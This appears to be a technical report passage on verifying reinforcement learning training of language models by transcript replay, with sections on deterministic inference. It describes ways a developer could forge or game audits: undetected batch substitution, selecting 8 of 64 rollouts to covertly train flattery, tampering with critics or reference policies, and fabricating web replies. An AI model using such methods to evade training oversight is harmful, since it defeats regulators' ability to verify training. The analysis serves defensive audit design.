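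A developer that wants to hide part of its training data has an easier task because it can keep its real checkpoints. It only has to replace the batches that contain forbidden examples with others that give nearly the same gradient. *zkUnlearner* (2025) lists two published ways to find such batches. The forger can control the random sampling of batches, or replace each forbidden example with its nearest neighbour in the same class.

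Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether a verifier would notice a forgery in networks with up to 5.7 million weights. When they replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times as large as the largest error from an honest transcript if training used 32-bit numbers. It was about 100 times as large with bfloat16, a less precise format common in large models. But when they replaced one example in a batch of 100, the error under bfloat16 was sometimes no larger than that of an honest transcript. The easiest examples to replace were those the model already handled well, because they contribute little to the gradient.

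In the same study, honest replay with deterministic software on the same type of chip had no error, so a verifier would detect any replacement that changed the result. On a different type of chip, honest replay of one small network had an error of about $10^{-6}$, even with deterministic software. A verifier that set its tolerance at $10^{-8}$, the usual error on its own chip, would reject honest provers who used a different one.

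In reinforcement learning, rollouts for a prompt that all earn the same reward are an extreme case of the easily replaced example. GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero, so without an extra penalty term they contribute nothing to the gradient. The prover could record any text in their place and the update would still replay. The false text would not have influenced the model, but it could mislead the verifier about which tasks the model had practised.

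### Joined runs, extra data and hidden code

The remaining forgeries falsify the account of the whole run. The memorization test detects checkpoints interpolated to join two runs, but a forger might pass it by briefly training each interpolated checkpoint on the stated data. Choi and colleagues suggest that this extra training might show up as unusually large weight changes.

A prover that trains on undeclared data can keep the weight changes looking normal by skipping some of the declared data. Replay would still expose the mismatch, but only in the segments the verifier picks. The memorization test can flag the skipped data in fixed-data training, where each step lowers the loss on its examples. GRPO raises the loss on rollouts with a negative advantage, so the test would need to account for the sign of each advantage.

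Even a perfect replay proves little if the training program is dishonest. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe such a program in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*. Its loss includes a hidden term that pulls the weights towards a stolen model, and a verifier who runs the same program gets the same result. They assume that the prover submits an executable file, which is hard to inspect. Baker and colleagues would require the prover to split its code into separate functions for the loss, the gradient and the update. The verifier could then replace the gradient function with one it trusts and focus on inspecting the rest. Baker and colleagues note that this structure also fits common reinforcement learning algorithms.

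Chang and colleagues propose a different defence. The verifier uses the checkpoints to construct artificial data that would produce a similar training path, trains new models on those data and measures their accuracy. It then accepts the claimant whose transcript yields the most accurate models. This may settle a dispute between an owner and a thief, but a regulator usually has no second transcript for comparison.

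### Why nobody has proved a protocol secure

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a proof-of-learning that withstands deliberate attack as an unsolved problem. Fang and colleagues argue that nobody can prove such a protocol robust without a better theory of optimization. A verifier would need to know how hardware noise behaves at every point of training to set the tightest safe tolerance, and nobody knows how to find this out. Nor does anyone know how to find a subset of steps whose validity guarantees the validity of all the others, which a verifier would need in order to replay only some of the steps.

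Knowing the final weights might reduce the computation needed to find a valid training path to them, and no theorem rules this out. Retraining alone may not reach them, because deep networks have many minima, whereas simple models can have a single one that every converged run reaches. Fang and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same data, differing only in their random choices, ended with weights about as far from each other as from zero.

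This argument is convincing about formal proofs, but it doesn't rule out practical assurance. Exact replay removes the uncertainty about noise. Random sampling can't guarantee that every step is valid, but it is likely to expose widespread fraud. Baker and colleagues add that a verifier able to account for nearly all of the prover's computing could limit how much computing the prover can use for forgery. Confidence would then rest on many failed attacks, as it does for the hash functions behind commitments, which nobody has proved secure either. But training transcripts have had far less scrutiny than the standard hash functions, which cryptographers have attacked for decades.

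### Data that come after the weights

Against crafted and reordered data, Choi and colleagues rely on deriving the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset. This defence fails for reinforcement learning for the following reason:

1. To build a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know the weights from which the step will start.
2. The hash denies the forger this knowledge only if the forger has to fix all the data before training.
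3. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current policy writes each batch, so the prover always knows the weights before the batch exists.
4. The defence therefore cannot stop the prover from crafting a batch to suit the weights.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge a possible exception to the first premise. Someone might find training examples that push the weights in the same direction almost regardless of their current values, and would then not need to know those values. No method for finding such examples was known when they wrote. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for signs of one by checking whether the gradients from different steps are suspiciously similar.

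Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning, and online learning in general, "as the data is unknown in advance". A rule requiring the data in advance would effectively ban on-policy training.

The defence can be extended to datasets that arrive one after another. The prover computes a new seed from each dataset and uses it to shuffle that dataset before training on it. Treating each batch of rollouts as a dataset in this way helps only if the order of the rollouts affects training. When the program makes a single update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, all the rollouts go into one average and their order is irrelevant.

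For R1-Zero, the program made 16 updates from each set of rollouts, so there was an order to shuffle. But the weights probably change little over 16 updates, and a prover that knows the weights at the first update can predict the gradients at the last fairly well. Zhang and colleagues also relied on weights changing slowly to speed up their forgery. They altered 100 batches at once, treating the weights as constant across them, and the forgery still passed.

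Baker and colleagues exclude less than Choi and colleagues do. They discuss partial re-execution, which replays sampled parts of a run, together with more than a dozen constraints that could rule out forgeries. Only one of these constraints, a verifiably random data order, has a footnote saying that it is not applicable when training generates its data iteratively, as in reinforcement learning with online learning. Replay and the other constraints on training remain available. They add that the gap "may be addressable" if the verifier can check that the prover did not generate the data in a way that helps an attack.

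Forging a reinforcement learning run may not be easy. The attempts to steer image classifiers failed even though the forger knew the weights. But a developer with something to hide is in a better position than Fang's thief, because it has the true checkpoints and all the intermediate data and only needs a more innocent explanation for them.

### A start that is already trained

Reinforcement learning of a language model also lacks a certified random start, because it normally begins from a trained model. If that model has no proof of its own, a prover could secretly do a reinforcement learning run, present the result as its starting model, and then declare a second, harmless run. Jia and colleagues require a chain of proofs to prevent this.

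Such a chain shows where the starting weights came from, but it can't make them unpredictable, because a developer that begins from its own language model knows those weights before it chooses any prompts.

A fixed start also weakens Choi and colleagues' informal argument, which relies on the many possible orderings of a network's hidden units. Runs that begin from the same trained model start with its units in the same order, so their final weights may lie much closer together. A tolerance that is safe for training from scratch may therefore be too loose to tell two such runs apart.

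### Samples that the prover cannot choose

Controlling how rollouts are generated might replace the lost defence. The weights, prompt, sampling program and random seed determine a rollout, apart from rounding and any outside replies. A protocol could therefore require that all training text be the policy's own samples, drawn with seeds that the prover did not choose. The prover could not then insert crafted text into the batch, even though it knows the weights, provided that the verifier can tell whether the policy generated a given text.

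If the prover can choose the random seeds, it can resample a batch until the result suits it, and every version will be authentic. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) builds the prover's identity into the seed, which protects against theft but does not by itself stop a prover from trying many seeds.

Deriving each seed from a hash of the latest checkpoint works only if replay is exact. If the verifier tolerates small errors, the prover can change the last digit of one weight to get a new hash and a new seed, and can repeat this as often as it likes. Baker and colleagues mention that a workload's outputs could be made to depend on a value the verifier provides, for example by changing the sampling seed. The verifier would have to release this value only after the prover has committed to the checkpoint.

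With exact replay, one value at the start of the run could be enough, as long as the prover has already committed to everything else that affects the result. That includes several further choices:

- **Prompts.** A prover that picks prompts after seeing the weights can favour those whose answers will push the model in the direction it wants. Prompts can exist before training, so the old defence still works for them. The prover commits to the list, and a hash determines the order. If the developer wants to adapt the prompts to the model's progress, it has to commit to the program that selects them.
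- **Environments.** Replies from a search engine or another tool become part of the rollout, and the prover may control what they contain. It would have to commit to the environment's code and initial state, so that the verifier can run it again. A live website does not allow this, and the verifier would need an independent record of the replies.
- **Rewards.** A changed reward turns the same rollouts into a different update. The prover should commit to the scoring program, including the weights of any model that does the scoring, and the verifier should score a sample of rollouts again. This does not reveal a harmful rule that was in the program from the beginning, so someone also has to inspect it.
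- **Discarded rollouts.** The prover may sample more rollouts than it trains on. The constraint here is a complete log of everything the policy sampled, along with a rule, fixed in advance, for what to keep.

### Keeping 8 rollouts out of 64

A small example shows how much the last of these choices matters. Suppose the declared reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy writes 64 answers to a prompt, and half of them are correct. A quarter of the answers flatter the user, which the reward ignores:

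| | Flattering | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 24 |
| Wrong | 8 | 24 |

If the prover trains on all 64 answers, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Half the flattering answers are correct, so the update neither encourages nor discourages flattery.

Now suppose the prover keeps only 8 answers, 4 correct and flattering and 4 wrong and plain. Half are still correct, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. But every flattering answer has a positive advantage and every plain one a negative one, so the update trains the model to flatter.

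To see how strong the effect is, let a single number $z$ control the probability of flattery, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for a flattering answer and $-p$ for a plain one. Averaging advantage times slope gives the gradient:

$$\text{all 64:}\quad \frac{8(1-p) - 24p - 8(1-p) + 24p}{64} = 0$$

$$\text{kept 8:}\quad \frac{4(1-p) + 4p}{8} = \frac12$$

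With a learning rate of 0.1, each step on 8 chosen answers raises $z$ by 0.05. After 44 steps, the share of flattering answers rises from 25% to 75%, as long as the policy keeps producing enough answers of both kinds. The policy wrote every answer used, the rewards are correct and the updates replay exactly, but the prover has in effect trained the model with a second, undeclared reward.

A prover that keeps 8 answers out of 64 can choose them in about 4.4 billion ways, and it can make a new selection for every prompt at every step. It can also easily predict the effect of keeping a flattering answer. The scheme of Choi and colleagues also lets the prover choose a 32-bit number, which has 4.3 billion possible values, but only once for the whole run. That number goes through a hash function, so the prover can't tell what a value will do without trying it.

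The prover can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already shows occasionally. If the policy does something in one answer out of a thousand, only about 6% of groups of 64 answers will contain an example. Repeated sampling with new seeds would remove this limit, so a verifier has to control the seeds as well as the selection.

A simple ban on discarding rollouts would also rule out some honest training systems. In *RollVerify*, sampling stops as soon as enough rollouts have finished to fill a batch. The program trains on those, trims any text from the unfinished ones that no longer fits the updated policy well enough, and saves what remains for later. Which rollouts finish first depends partly on machine speed, which a verifier cannot reproduce from the code and the seeds. A prover could influence the batch by deliberately slowing some machines. A rule based on the number of tokens generated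 would be easier to check, because it selects the same rollouts on any machine.

Even with all these choices bound, a prover could start many runs, each with a new random value from the verifier, and present only the one that gave the result it wanted. The verifier would have to register every run when it issues the value, and ask the prover what happened to any abandoned runs.

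## What a reinforcement learning transcript must record

A verifier can hold the prover only to choices that appear in the transcript. In reinforcement learning, the choices to record include how the program samples text and where the rewards come from. These choices may involve a second network, human raters or the live web.

### One step as a chain of functions

With all its inputs written out, a training step looks like this:

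$$q_t = \text{select}(P,\ h_t,\ s_t)$$
$$o_t = \text{sample}(W_t,\ q_t,\ s_t,\ E)$$
$$r_t = \text{reward}(q_t,\ o_t)$$
$$A_t = \text{advantage}(r_t)$$
$$(W_{t+1},\ M_{t+1}) = \text{update}(W_t,\ M_t,\ o_t,\ A_t,\ W_{\text{ref}})$$

The program picks the prompts $q_t$ from a list $P$ using random numbers $s_t$. If the selection adapts to the model's progress, the program also uses the results so far, $h_t$. The policy with weights $W_t$ generates the rollouts $o_t$, which also include any replies from the environment $E$. The program computes rewards $r_t$ and advantages $A_t$ from the rollouts, then updates the weights and the optimizer's state $M_t$. Some versions also use a frozen reference policy, $W_{\text{ref}}$.

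If the transcript holds every intermediate result, the verifier can check one line without redoing the others. For example, it can rescore a recorded answer without resampling it. The text takes much less storage than the weights. For INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues sampled 4,096 rollouts per round, 16 for each of 256 prompts. At an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout and 4 bytes per token, a round would fill 66 megabytes. One copy of the weights took 62 gigabytes.

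Besides the weights and the optimizer's running averages, a checkpoint has to hold the optimizer's step counters, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and in the data (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). If any of these is missing, replay can diverge from the original run even if the weights are right. With all of them recorded, *ReplayAudit* reports a bit-for-bit replay of 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the position in the data becomes the position in the prompt list, and the random numbers also affect what the policy writes.

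The order of events matters too. As in *OVIG*, Xia and colleagues have the auditor draw which steps to replay only after the provider has sealed the record. In reinforcement learning, the verifier must also supply a random value for the sampling seeds after the first commitments and before the first rollout.

| Input | When the prover commits to it | Can the verifier recompute it? |
|---|---|---|
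| Prompts and selection rule | Before the run | Yes, from the list, the seed and the log of earlier results |
| Sampling program, settings and seeds | Before the run, except for the verifier's random value | Yes, if sampling repeats bit for bit |
| Reference policy | Before the run | It never changes, so comparing hashes is enough |
| Critic | Starting weights before the run, later states with each checkpoint | Yes, by replaying it together with the policy |
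| Rule-based reward | Before the run | Yes |
| Learned reward model | Before the run, with its own transcript | Yes, both the scores and the training |
| Model acting as judge | Before the run, if the prover has the weights | Only if its output is repeatable |
| Human labels | When the rater gives them, before training uses them | No |
| Replies from a sandbox or simulator | Code and initial state before the run | Usually |
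| Replies from live websites | As they arrive | No |

Some developers already keep parts of such a record. *FSPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on a limited budget, includes a checklist for its GRPO run. The checklist covers the source code version, a hash of the settings, a log of actions and outcomes, and a receipt from the program that evaluates the tasks. Most items have a replay check, but the evaluator's receipt has none.

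### Prompts and sampling

Outside contributors to INTELLECT-2 might have picked easy problems if given the choice. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore select each contributor's problems using a seed computed from the contributor's address, the training step and the number of batches the contributor has already submitted for that step. Validators repeat the calculation to confirm that the contributor worked on the assigned problems. A regulator could select problems the same way, using its own random value in place of the address.

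The training program also discarded every group of answers that all earned the same reward, and kept sampling until it had a full batch. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 answers are correct in 44% of groups. A verifier can easily check that the program followed this rule, but only if the transcript includes the discarded groups.

The transcript must also record small details of the calculation. The probabilities that INTELLECT-2's sampling software reported were not numerically stable, so the training machines recalculated them for GRPO's ratio. The team also capped this ratio at 4 for tokens in answers with a negative advantage, which ordinary GRPO does not do. A verifier who replayed the run with the textbook formula could get weights that differ from those recorded in an honest transcript.

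### The reference policy and the critic

Many versions of reinforcement learning penalize the policy for drifting from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before the run. The prover can commit to the reference policy with one hash, and the verifier checks that the hash matches the starting checkpoint. Without this check, a prover could secretly train a model to behave in a forbidden way and then declare that model as the reference. Even if all the answers earned the same reward, the penalty would pull the policy towards the forbidden behaviour. This attack resembles the hidden loss term that Chang and colleagues described, but here the training code can be ordinary.

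Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the predecessor of GRPO, uses a second network, called a critic, to predict rewards. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), the critic starts from the same base model as the policy but has its own trainable weights and learning rate. In simplified form, the advantage is the reward minus the critic's prediction. If a correct answer earns 1, a prediction of 0.9 gives an advantage of +0.1, but a prediction of 1.5 gives −0.5. A prover could therefore tamper with the critic to discourage correct answers while reporting every reward truthfully.

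The transcript needs the critic's starting weights, optimizer state and checkpoints, and the verifier has to replay the policy and critic together. Choi and colleagues exclude the joint training of several models for the same reason they exclude reinforcement learning. GRPO runs are easier to check because they have no critic.

### Where the rewards come from

**Rules.** Anyone with the scoring program can rerun it. The prover commits to the code, the answer key or tests, and the time and memory limits. The limits matter because a slow solution may pass a test on one machine and fail it on another. INTELLECT-2's reward also depended on response length. Each prompt asked for a certain number of tokens, and the program subtracted 0.0003 for every token above or below that number. A correct response of 2,500 tokens earns 0.85 if the prompt asked for 2,000, and 0.55 if it asked for 4,000. The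 record must therefore contain the exact prompt, including the requested length.

The check that Jaghouar and colleagues describe for reported rewards and advantages tests only whether these values fall within set bounds. A contributor who reported a reward of 1 for a wrong answer would pass it.

**Learned reward models.** When a task has no single right answer, developers often train a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons which answers people prefer. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls this the breakthrough behind ChatGPT. A verifier with the reward model's weights can easily recompute its scores, but needs another transcript to find out where the weights came from. The reward model usually starts from a language model, and the answers that people compared came from some earlier model. Both models have their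 own training histories, which go back to randomly initialized weights or human judgements.

If the prover wants to keep the reward model secret, it can supply a cryptographic proof with each score. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, built such a system for reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to generate and 2 to 5 seconds to check. One update of R1-Zero uses 512 rollouts, and proving their scores at 50 seconds each would take about seven hours. The longest texts tested had 1,024 tokens, and reasoning models often write far more. For now, these proofs are practical only for spot checks. They also apply to a version of the reward model with simplified arithmetic, which agreed with the original on 93.5 to 99% of pairs of answers.

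The same experiments show why each score must be tied to its context. An ordinary proof that a model had computed a score remained valid after Liao and colleagues swapped details such as the request or the model version. Their own system rejected all these swaps, but it does not cover the conversion of text into tokens or show that the reward model is well trained.

**Judges.** Some developers have a general language model grade the answers according to written instructions. If the prover runs the judge itself, it can commit to the weights and the instructions, as with any reward model. If it pays for another company's model, it can't commit to the weights, and asking again may give a different verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put the same questions repeatedly to two OpenAI models. At a temperature of 1 (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens), 13.3% of one model's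 verdicts and 13.9% of the other's flipped. At a temperature of 0, which is meant to remove the randomness, the rates were still 2.8% and 7.9%. Earlier studies summarized in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

A verifier who queries the judge again has to tolerate mismatches in a few percent of the verdicts, so a dishonest prover could change that many unnoticed. The company that runs the judge could prevent this by signing each verdict it sends.

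**Human labels.** A verifier can't rerun a human judgement, but a rater can sign each choice together with a hash of the answers on the screen, and the prover can commit to the signed labels before training on them. The verifier then knows that the prover did not alter a label afterwards or invent one without a rater's help. As with rollouts, the prover should also log the labels it decides not to use. The verifier can't tell from the signatures whether the prover told the raters what to prefer.

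### Replies from tools and websites

A verifier can repeat a tool call only if it can restore the state in which the policy made the call. For example, a command that reads a file returns a different result after the policy deletes the file. *TVCACHE* (2026) describes a system that reuses earlier tool results to save time, but only when the sandbox, the isolated computer where the tools run, is in exactly the same state as it was for the earlier call.

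*Davinci-Tool* (2026) records the initial state of the environment, every action and reply in order, and the final state. Before comparing states, its software removes timestamps and temporary identifiers that do not matter for the task. A verifier can also remove these from states, but it must keep the replies exactly as the policy read them, because even a timestamp can influence the next token.

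A language model can also simulate the tools. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) stores the simulator's earlier replies for it to consult, to keep it from answering the same call differently each time. With 16 attempts at a task and 10 calls in each, the store holds at most 160 replies. A prover could also commit to the simulator's weights and seeds, and the verifier could then regenerate the replies as it does the policy's text.

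Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tried environment replay on complete but very small training runs. The tasks were CartPole, in which the policy balances a pole on a cart, and Acrobot, in which it swings up a two-part arm. The policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and fewer than 5,000 weights. For each task, Liu trained three variants from eight random seeds, for 300 episodes each. A ledger recorded every action, reward and resulting state, along with hashes of the weights before and after every update. Each entry's hash included the previous entry's hash, so a later edit would break the chain.

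The ledgers held about 4.3 million environment steps and 14,400 updates. Liu repeated the recorded actions in the simulators for about 2.9 million steps, and every result matched exactly. When Liu changed a single reward in a copy of one log, the check rejected the copy at that entry. An early version of the ledger also hashed labels that did not affect training, so identical runs got different hashes. The final version hashes only data that affects the update.

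According to Liu, these checks show that nobody edited the record afterwards and that the environment reproduces it. They do not show that the recording program logged what actually happened, or that the record came from the claimed training procedure. They also do not recover the optimizer's state, the gradients or the random numbers. Replay takes the recorded actions as given, so it doesn't test whether the policy chose them or whether the updates followed from the rewards. Liu did not test replay across different hardware.

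A live website can't be returned to an earlier state, so the transcript must store the replies that agents received. In the training run for *LiteResearcher* (2026), agents made 45.8 million searches and 27.4 million page visits. If each reply took 10 kilobytes, they would fill about 730 gigabytes, as much as 12 copies of INTELLECT-2's weights. Storing that much data is feasible, but a stored page does not show that the website sent it.

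Developers can avoid the problem by training on a saved copy of the web, but they disagree about how much this reduces performance. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compares two models, one trained with a local copy of Wikipedia and the other with live Google searches. The live version was 1.88 percentage points more accurate, but training it took 13 times as long. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that agents trained on static or simulated web data consistently do worse than those trained on the live web. The *ProMMSearchAgent* comparison isolates the effect better because only the search tool differs, but it covers a single pass over the training data. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes using both the live web and a simulated environment with a local Wikipedia database.

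### Open problem 11

In their plan for zero-knowledge proofs of training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list reinforcement learning as open problem 11. They would have to extend their design in five ways:

- The developer adds the sampling seeds and settings to the committed description of the training step.
- The proof shows that the stored rollouts are what the committed policy produces with those seeds.
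- The description refers to the reference policy, typically the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, which has its own proof.
- A rule-based reward goes directly into the description. A learned reward model needs a separate commitment for its own training run.
- For each sampled token, the proof checks whether clipping applied.

Proving rollouts this way requires sampling that repeats bit for bit. The list omits the critic, although PPO is one of the methods it is meant to cover, as well as tool replies and human labels. A more general method might cover part of the chain sooner. *Training Witnesses* describes a system that can certify any self-contained update program, but reports tests only on pre-training. The system would treat the rollouts as given data, so a verifier would still have to check the sampling and scoring separately.

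Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with rule-based rewards for mathematics and code, as in DeepSeek-R1, because such runs need no proof for a reward model. This is also a good starting point for replay because, with GRPO and no tools, the policy is the only network in training and no outsider contributes to the data.

### Three runs

Training on mathematics problems with an answer checker comes closest to allowing a complete proof. For a run like the mathematical part of INTELLECT-2, a verifier with the full transcript could recompute the prompts, rewards, advantages and updates, and also the rollouts if sampling is exact. The verifier would still have to trust the starting model, QwQ-32B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. Before training, the developers also removed problems that were too easy or too hard for another model. The verifier doesn't need a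 proof of this filtering to inspect the committed list of problems.

Suppose a developer doing preference training collects 100,000 comparisons from human raters, trains a reward model on them and then uses it to train the policy. The comparisons exist before the reward model's training starts, so the developer can derive their training order from a hash of the dataset, as Choi and colleagues require. A verifier can then confirm both training runs by replaying them, but must take the labels and the starting models on trust. If the developer secretly told its raters to prefer flattering answers, the reward model would learn to reward flattery and every step would still replay correctly.

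The verifier can look for such instructions by having its own raters judge some of the same pairs. Suppose independent raters agree on 75% of pairs and the instructions reversed 10% of the labels. Agreement would fall to 70%, and a sample of about 900 pairs would usually be enough to detect the drop. If the instructions reversed only 1% of the labels, the verifier would need about 82,000 pairs, most of the dataset. It could manage with fewer if it suspected that the instructions concerned flattery and sampled only pairs in which one answer flatters the user.

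If the agent used a live browser, the verifier can insert the recorded pages where they occurred and check that the policy wrote everything else. It can also recompute the prompts, the advantages and the updates. But it has to trust the recorded pages, and also the reward if that depends on what happened on a website, such as whether a booking went through. A prover could invent pages that lead the agent into behaviour the prover wants to train. To prevent this, the verifier could route the browser's traffic through its own server, which would decrypt and hash each page. The prover could still set up real websites for the purpose, so the verifier would also have to examine which sites the agent visited. In a run the size of LiteResearcher's, that would mean sampling from 27.4 million page visits.

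## Regenerating rollouts exactly

A verifier that could regenerate every rollout bit for bit could confirm that the declared policy generated the recorded text. Ordinary software does not allow this, because the same weights, prompt and random seed can produce different text on different runs. Engineers have found the causes and can remove most of them, but doing so slows training, and the verifier needs the same hardware and software as the prover.

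### What a random seed fixes

An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, is a program that runs a model to produce text. For each new token, the engine calculates a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, then draws one at random, favouring high scores. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) explains how SGLang makes this draw repeatable. The engine uses the seed to compute a random number for each token, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigned to it.

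Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.000 and 1.900, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.300 and 0.401. The totals are 2.300 and 2.301, so the sampler picks the second token. Replaying with the same seed always gives the same random numbers, but the logits come from a very long chain of rounded additions and can change slightly. If rounding makes the second logit 1.898 on replay, its total falls to 2.299 and the sampler picks the first token instead.

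Each rollout also needs its own seed. SGLang's deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 unless a request specifies another, according to the documentation page *deterministic inference*. If a GRPO program kept this default, all the answers to a prompt would be identical and earn the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them. The transcript therefore has to include the rule for assigning seeds to rollouts.

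### Why the same sum comes out differently

As in the replay of gradient steps, rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from September 2025, gives an extreme example with three numbers:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of $10^{20}$. The article also takes eight numbers that should add up to zero and adds them in 10,000 random orders, which gives 102 different results.

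When a language model generates text, the engine processes many requests together, and the mix changes from moment to moment. The engine adds numbers in a fixed order for a given batch, but that order can change when the batch does. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the variation doesn't come from the GPU's thousands of threads finishing in an unpredictable order, which had been a common explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

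Batch size affects how the engine divides the work. With many requests, each GPU core can calculate a whole sum, but with few, some cores would be idle, so the engine splits each sum among several cores. For example, it might calculate a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens in one piece when the batch is large and in four pieces of 250 when the batch is small.

The engine may also switch to a different kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traced several of these switches. One kernel for attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, splits its work into a number of pieces that depends on the batch. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, take their settings from the table row whose token count is closest to the batch's. When several GPUs combine their results,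 the number of bytes they send determines the method.

Prefix caching has a similar effect. Engines keep intermediate results for text they have already processed, so that 16 rollouts from one prompt don't each have to process it again. Suppose the attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, so that 128 tokens processed together need four blocks. If 80 of them are already in the cache and the kernel handles these separately, they take three blocks and the other 48 take two, so the sum has five parts instead of four.

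The number of GPUs matters too. Under tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each layer's matrices. Each GPU computes part of a sum, and then they add the parts together, so a sum split across four GPUs is added in a different order than the same sum split across two.

### How one token changes the rest

These differences are tiny, but once one of them changes a token, the model continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times to write about the physicist Richard Feynman. Even at a temperature of 0, with no random draw, the engine produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

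Such differences are more likely to appear in longer rollouts. Suppose rounding changes one token in 10,000. A rollout of 4,000 tokens, the average for INTELLECT-2, then has a 67% chance of being reproduced exactly. In a round of 4,096 rollouts, about 1,350 would differ. The next update would then differ, and so would all the text sampled after it.

Most of these changes don't affect the reward. Xin and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, again at temperature 0. With SGLang's standard settings, the text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. A verifier who compared only answers or rewards would miss nearly all the differences, even though every token affects the gradient.

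### Kernels that ignore the batch

A request is batch-invariant if its output bits are the same no matter which other requests the engine processes with it. To achieve this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation that involve long sums. The new attention kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so it splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232 however busy the engine is. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

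Less than two weeks later, SGLang's developers had built these kernels into their engine and reduced the average slowdown to 34%. They also combined the engine with the training program slime and reported that two separate GRPO runs on an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves. At the time, SGLang's batch-invariant mode did not support mixture-of-experts models or tensor parallelism over more than two GPUs. vLLM also has a batch-invariant mode. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from the vLLM project, describes using it in a reinforcement learning run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the engine and the trainer matched bit for bit.

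Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, addressed the number of GPUs. Their method, TBIK, adds numbers in pairs, then adds the pairs together, and so on, in a fixed tree. For eight numbers, the order is

$$\big((a_1+a_2)+(a_3+a_4)\big)+\big((a_5+a_6)+(a_7+a_8)\big)$$

One GPU can calculate the whole expression, two can take half each, or four can take a pair each, and the additions still happen in the same order. The researchers ran an 8-billion-parameter model with fixed seeds in 12 configurations, combining four numbers of GPUs with three batch sizes. On problems from a mathematics competition, the standard engine gave 12 different texts per problem. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average to 7.87, and adding TBIK reduced it to 1. Together the two methods made generation 22 to 63%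 slower. vLLM's *IsoExec* (August 2026) introduced kernels whose results also match across two other ways of dividing a model among GPUs.

Developers have their own reasons to want exact reproducibility. In most systems, an inference engine generates the rollouts, and a separate training program recalculates the probability of every token. If the two round differently, the policy that generated the text differs slightly from the one being trained, so on-policy learning becomes slightly off-policy. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through a run with this mismatch, while a run in which the two programs agreed exactly remained stable. Adding a correction term to the objective also prevented the collapse, so developers can manage without exact agreement.

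DeepSeek, a leading developer, made bitwise agreement between training and inference a design goal for its largest model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two attention kernels that add numbers in the same order. One computes attention for a whole text on a single GPU core, while the other splits a text across several cores so that they don't sit idle when little work is left. The report calls the overall overhead minimal but gives no figure.

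### Detent

Detent, a system that Xin and colleagues published in November 2026, comes closest to what a verifier of reinforcement learning needs. Many fast kernels already add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, and the output bits change only because the engine switches between kernels. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM solve this by allowing only one slow but safe kernel for each operation. Detent keeps the fast kernels and controls the code that chooses among them. It analyses this code to find the fewest values it must fix so that the batch can't affect the choice, then searches for the permitted values that run fastest on the expected workload. For Llama-3.1-70B, it had to fix six values.

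The researchers tested replay on three models with 8, 30 and 70 billion parameters, running the larger two on four GPUs each. For each model, they sampled 512 answers to mathematics problems at temperature 1, then regenerated them with other requests in the batch and different amounts of text in the cache. All 512 matched bit for bit. At 1,024 tokens per answer, the engine generated text at 0.84 to 0.92 times its speed with standard settings, and 1.15 to 1.35 times the speed of SGLang's deterministic mode. The 512 matches alone can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, but the analysis also supports the result because it rules out every way the batch could affect the choice of kernel.

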